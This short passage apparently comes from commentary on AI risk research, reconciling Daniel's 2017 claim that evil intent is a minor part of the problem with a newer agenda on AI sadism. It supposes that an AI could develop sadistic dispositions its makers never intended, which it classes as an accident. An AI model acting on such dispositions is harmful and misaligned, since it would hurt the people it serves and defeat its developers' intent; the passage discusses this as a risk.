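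That emphasis can be consistent with Daniel's 2017 claim, made on behalf of the same organisation, that evil intent is only a tiny part of the problem. The sadism described in the newer agenda could arise in an AI whose makers never wanted it, and Daniel's classification would count that as an accident.
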